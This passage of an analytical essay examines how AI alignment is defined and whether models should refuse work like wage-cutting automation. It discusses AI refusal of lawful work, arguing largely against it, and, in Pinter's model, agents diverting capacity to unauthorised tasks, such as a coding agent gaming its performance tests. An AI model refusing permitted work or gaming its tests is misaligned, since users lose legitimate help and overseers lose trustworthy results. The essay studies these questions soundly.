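### When people disagree

A society would have to agree on a welfare function before anyone could build it into a machine. Voting does not always settle such questions. Suppose a country has three groups of equal size and must choose between banning a kind of automation, allowing it, and allowing it but taxing the owners to compensate workers.

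| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Tax | Ban | Allow |
| Owners | Allow | Tax | Ban |
| People who dislike automation, but dislike taxes more | Ban | Allow | Tax |

Two of the three groups prefer the tax to a ban, two prefer a ban to untaxed automation, and two prefer untaxed automation to the tax. Whichever policy the country adopts, a majority would prefer a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

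In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. He considered methods that turn everyone's rankings of three or more options into one complete and consistent ranking for society, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options without regard to what people think of a third. If such a method works for every possible set of rankings, it must copy the ranking of one person, a dictator. Adding up incomes avoids the theorem because it uses amounts as well as rankings, but people would still have to agree that incomes are the right thing to add up.

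Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial ordering, which ranks options only where people broadly agree. They formally define an AI as socially misaligned if it makes a choice that society generally agrees is worse than another. Their definition does not specify what the AI should choose when there is no such agreement.

Everyone in the factory would prefer compensated automation, which leaves each worker with 11 and the owner with 300, to no automation. A unanimous ranking can therefore put compensated automation above no automation. But it can't rank uncompensated automation against either, because the owner likes it best and the workers like it least. Korinek and Balwit would also accept near-universal agreement. If the factory were a whole society, 100 of its 101 members would oppose uncompensated automation, which would probably be enough to make the AI socially misaligned.

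A real country also contains customers who want cheaper goods, pensioners who own shares, and workers in other trades. Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less. They also point out that most societies let firms compete even when one firm's success hurts its rivals, so a company's AI can take a competitor's customers and still be socially aligned. Many societies similarly allow lawful automation even when it hurts workers, so an AI that cut the factory's wages by a fifth might also count as socially aligned.

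Korinek and Balwit suggest that nearly everyone would object to building AI that displaced all human labour without making sure that people had enough to live on. Their definition of alignment therefore rules out destitution more clearly than it rules out 30 years of flat pay.

### Definitions that refer to "us"

Other well-known definitions go beyond a single operator but leave much of the same question open. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, proposed that AI should aim for humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". He described this as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wished we were. On this view, an AI would have to work out what the factory owner and the workers would want after much more learning and reflection together, rather than simply act on the owner's actual wish for more profit.

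They might or might not agree to share the gains, because some conflicts of interest remain however much people reflect. Nobody can carry out this process and check the answer, so an AI that claimed to know the result would be asking everyone else to trust it.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, proposed the term "impact aligned" in 2020 for an AI that does nothing "we" would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic. This definition covers what an AI does as well as what it is trying to do, so the workers' losses could count against the AI. But the workers and the owner would disagree about whether the new production line is bad, and Korinek and Balwit note that the definition doesn't specify who "we" are or how many of us must agree.

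In a 2020 survey of AI alignment, the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several things an AI could be aligned with, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Suppose the owner tells his AI to cut costs by a fifth. He might intend to save the business. If he knew that some of his staff would lose their homes, he might prefer a smaller cut, and his values might include a duty to people who had worked for him for 20 years. An AI aligned with his informed preferences or values could treat the workers much better than one aligned with his instructions, but only because this owner cares about them.

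Gabriel argued that because people hold different moral beliefs, we should look for fair principles they could all endorse, not try to identify one true morality. That is a reasonable aim for a constitution or a law, but it is much less help to an AI that must decide right away whether to draw up a plan for redundancies.

### Why keep the definition narrow?

Christiano accepted that a broader definition of alignment would be defensible, but he preferred a narrow one because the broader kind includes many problems that he considered much less urgent and that probably need completely different methods. Economists, voters and unions have worked for centuries on how to divide a factory's income, for example, whereas getting a machine to try to do what someone wants is mainly a problem for computer scientists.

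The factory example gives some support to this view. If the government taxes the owner 200 and gives the money to the workers, the outcome is acceptable by all three welfare measures. If it doesn't, the outcome is unacceptable by two of them. The software and its behavior are the same in both cases, so an engineer couldn't tell from the code whether the workers were better or worse off.

The narrow problem may also have to be solved first. If a parliament required AI systems to tell staff honestly how their employer was using the systems, the law would achieve little unless somebody knew how to make a system reliably honest. An AI that doesn't do what its operator wants could also fail to do what a regulator wants, so people who want AI to serve society also need a solution to Christiano's problem.

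Critics of the narrow definition worry that if "alignment" covers only the relation between an AI and its operator, people may treat everything else as somebody else's job or as a problem that can wait. Some AI safety researchers raised this objection soon after Christiano published his definition, although they had other omissions in mind, such as protecting people's values from manipulation.

The objection has some force for wages, since workers have good reason to bargain early. That is a reason to work on both problems at once, but it doesn't mean they need the same name.

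A more practical danger is that the word "aligned" will mislead the public. A company that advertises its AI as "aligned" may mean that the AI follows its customers' instructions, while a worker who reads the advertisement may think the AI is good for people like her. Saying "aligned with its operator" would avoid most of the confusion.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

AI companies use more than a one-line definition of alignment when they train their models. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and neither wants a model that simply obeys its operator. Askell and colleagues call Anthropic's constitution the final authority on Claude's character, but acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to it and that some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit it.

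Apart from its general concern for third parties, Anthropic's clearest limit on Claude's obedience is that Claude should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics* explains that the company wants Claude to refuse such requests as a conscientious objector, even if they come from Anthropic. The constitution compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters, or an employee refusing to break competition law.

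Governments have always depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse an order. Perfectly obedient machines would remove that check, but AI that was also willing to refuse might preserve part of it. Such an AI would be less intent-aligned with its commander, and most people would think it better for that reason.

But the limit probably would not help the factory workers, because an owner who lawfully automates his factory is not seizing power illegitimately. If 10,000 owners do the same, a great deal of income and influence may pass from workers to owners, even though no single request looks improper.

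The place of workers' livelihoods is less settled. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* lists "What about our jobs?" among its questions about the document. In its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic assesses its progress under five headings, one of which is "AI's benefits are shared by everyone". The company says it controls some outcomes directly but needs governments and other organisations to help achieve others. Sharing the benefits is a goal for Anthropic, and it doesn't tell Claude what to do when a customer wants to replace his staff.

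OpenAI revised its guidance, the Model Spec, in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand human values well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company now wants models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and the circumstances of those affected.

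A generous reading of this would cover the factory workers, since lower pay is a foreseeable consequence of the owner's plan. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and the owner's intent is clear. Mowshowitz (2026) also reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the company has made controlling side effects a "user-level" principle, which a user can explicitly override. He regrets the change, although it may make little practical difference.

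Users still cannot override certain rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) set out "red-line principles" against using its models for the most severe harms, such as acts of violence, and Mowshowitz reports that the new version keeps them unchanged. A pay cut of a fifth is far less severe, so a model that followed OpenAI's guidance would probably help the owner automate, perhaps after mentioning what would happen to his staff.

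### Should AI refuse to cut wages?

A company could go further and train its models to refuse work that would lower people's pay. The main argument against this comes from OpenAI, which says that if it trained models to obey or refuse instructions based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. OpenAI would rather protect its users' freedom to make choices that others dislike. The new Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose".

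Although OpenAI has a commercial interest in this position, because customers pay for AI that does what they ask, the argument is still good. Workers can vote out a government whose labour policy they dislike, but they have no such power over a model or the people who trained it. Korinek and Balwit similarly argue that a perfect altruist who ran an AI for everyone's benefit would solve the problem of social alignment, but would become a dictator as soon as he misjudged what people wanted or they changed their minds.

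The AI would also need to predict which projects lower wages, when economists still disagree about what happened to workers in Britain 200 years ago. If it refused every project that might displace somebody, it would block many improvements that make most workers better off.

A single refusal would also achieve little. Suppose ten similar factories compete for workers in the same town, and the AI at one of them refuses to automate. The other nine automate, and pay in the town falls to a little over 8. The owner of the tenth factory can then hire at that wage too, so his workers lose almost as much as everyone else. He could instead buy his AI from another supplier, and competition may force him to.

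Refusal could have a large effect if one company supplied AI to most employers, or if all the suppliers agreed on the same rule. But then a few private companies would decide how fast a whole country automated. Nobody would have elected the people making that decision, and this would matter more as the refusal protected more workers.

A milder option is for the AI to say that it thinks a plan will hurt people and then leave the decision to the user, as a human adviser can with a client. OpenAI's new guidance allows this, asking models to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully, and to raise such points when appropriate. The factory owner's AI could tell him that he would still double his income if he repaid his workers in full. Some owners would listen, particularly those who need their remaining staff to cooperate. An owner under heavy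 pressure from competitors probably would not, so such advice can help in some cases but cannot replace a tax or a wage agreement.

### Aligning the economy

If the owner's wishes are the problem, one could try to change the conditions that produce them. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI will not serve human wellbeing unless the economy that produces it does. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers, making most people poorer. Hinton blames the capitalist system for this, not AI.

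O'Neill and colleagues subscribe to post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should stop treating GDP growth as a goal. They would replace optimising with "satisficing", which means aiming for a good enough result instead of the best possible one. If the factory's AI were told to satisfice, it might look for any plan that kept the business profitable and everyone's pay at 10 or more. They would also treat AI as a commons, a resource that people govern together, and favour tools that help workers over agents that act by themselves. If AI replaced most labour, they would support a wealth tax and a universal basic income.

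O'Neill and colleagues are right that an owner's wishes depend partly on what his competitors do and what the law allows, and that a definition that takes those wishes as given leaves this out. Their case against growth is much less convincing on pay. British wages recovered when output began to grow faster, and growth allows an owner to compensate workers and still come out ahead. If automation had raised the factory owner's income only to 400, total income would have stayed at 1,200, and repaying the workers would have used up his entire gain. O'Neill and colleagues have other reasons to oppose growth, including environmental damage and evidence that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met, but these don't show that slower growth would help workers keep their share.

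*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) instead treats misalignment as a problem that markets may partly correct. It models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing capacity to a task the owner never authorised. For example, a coding agent might work on passing its performance tests instead of writing good software. This is a failure of direct alignment, almost the opposite of the factory case, where the AI does exactly what the owner wants.

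Misalignment lowers wages in Pinter's model because useful AI makes workers more productive. Output depends on labour and useful AI through a Cobb–Douglas formula, so when agents divert capacity, each worker produces less and wages fall. Suppose a 1 per cent increase in useful AI raises output by 0.3 per cent, and the agents divert a fifth of their capacity. With the same number of workers, wages are then about 6.5 per cent lower than with fully obedient AI (0.8^0.3 ≈ 0.935).

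The fall in wages also limits how much the agents divert, because it makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable and the agents care somewhat about profit. But Pinter also assumes that diversion makes a costly economy-wide accident more likely. The prospect of an accident weakens this restraint because it reduces the expected reward for useful work more than the reward for cheating. In some cases the economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

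Firms may also install too much AI, because each one ignores the risk it creates for the others. A small coordinated cut in AI use can then make people better off. But in a version of the model with two industries, Pinter constructs a case where firms in one industry install too little AI, so a charge on AI could help or harm depending on which industry paid it.

The size of these effects is almost unknown. To choose realistic numbers, Pinter asked leading AI models for estimates, which suggested relatively little diversion for now. This is weak evidence, partly because AI models were estimating how much AI agents misbehave. Pinter's model is more useful for showing that better intent alignment raises pay when AI makes workers more productive, as Pinter assumes, but can lower it when AI takes over their work.

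### What belongs in a definition and what belongs in law

Korinek and Balwit think society should impose some norms directly on AI systems as well as on the people who operate them. One of their reasons is that software can be easier to check than people. When individual loan officers decided who could borrow, it was hard to prove that they were biased, but a regulator can give a lending model thousands of applications that differ only in the applicant's race and compare its decisions.

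This gives a fairly good way to sort the omissions. An AI might deceive staff, discriminate against job applicants or break employment law in the course of one task, and someone can test for these things. It makes sense for developers to train AI to avoid them, even if the operator would prefer otherwise. A general fall in wages, by contrast, results from the decisions of thousands of firms, and whether it leaves workers poorer also depends on taxes and benefits that no single AI controls. Laws and wage agreements can deal with that directly, and voters can change them if they turn out badly.

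People who favour a broader definition can reply that this puts too much faith in the law. Korinek and Balwit give the example of mass surveillance, which governments once had little need to outlaw because it would have cost too much. When AI made it cheap, the old laws were no longer enough. Labour law may have a similar gap, because legislators wrote most of it when employers could not do without workers. Parliaments are slow to change laws, and the owners who gain from automation can spend some of the money lobbying against reform.

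That is a serious objection, but building wage protection into AI would not avoid it. The same owners would be the AI companies' customers and could pressure those companies as easily as they could pressure a parliament. Workers would have even less say over how a company trains its AI than over a law. The better response to slow legislation is to start work on it earlier.

Illegitimate concentration of power is the strongest candidate for an exception. We normally rely on constitutions, courts and elections to prevent it, but they can't repair the damage if AI has already helped someone disable them. A parliament that is late to tax AI profits can still tax them the following year, unless it has lost its power. This is a good reason to train AI now to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, as Anthropic is trying to do, even though it makes the AI less aligned with some of its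 operators. It is hard, however, to define "illegitimate" narrowly enough that the model doesn't overrule ordinary political and business decisions, such as automating a factory.
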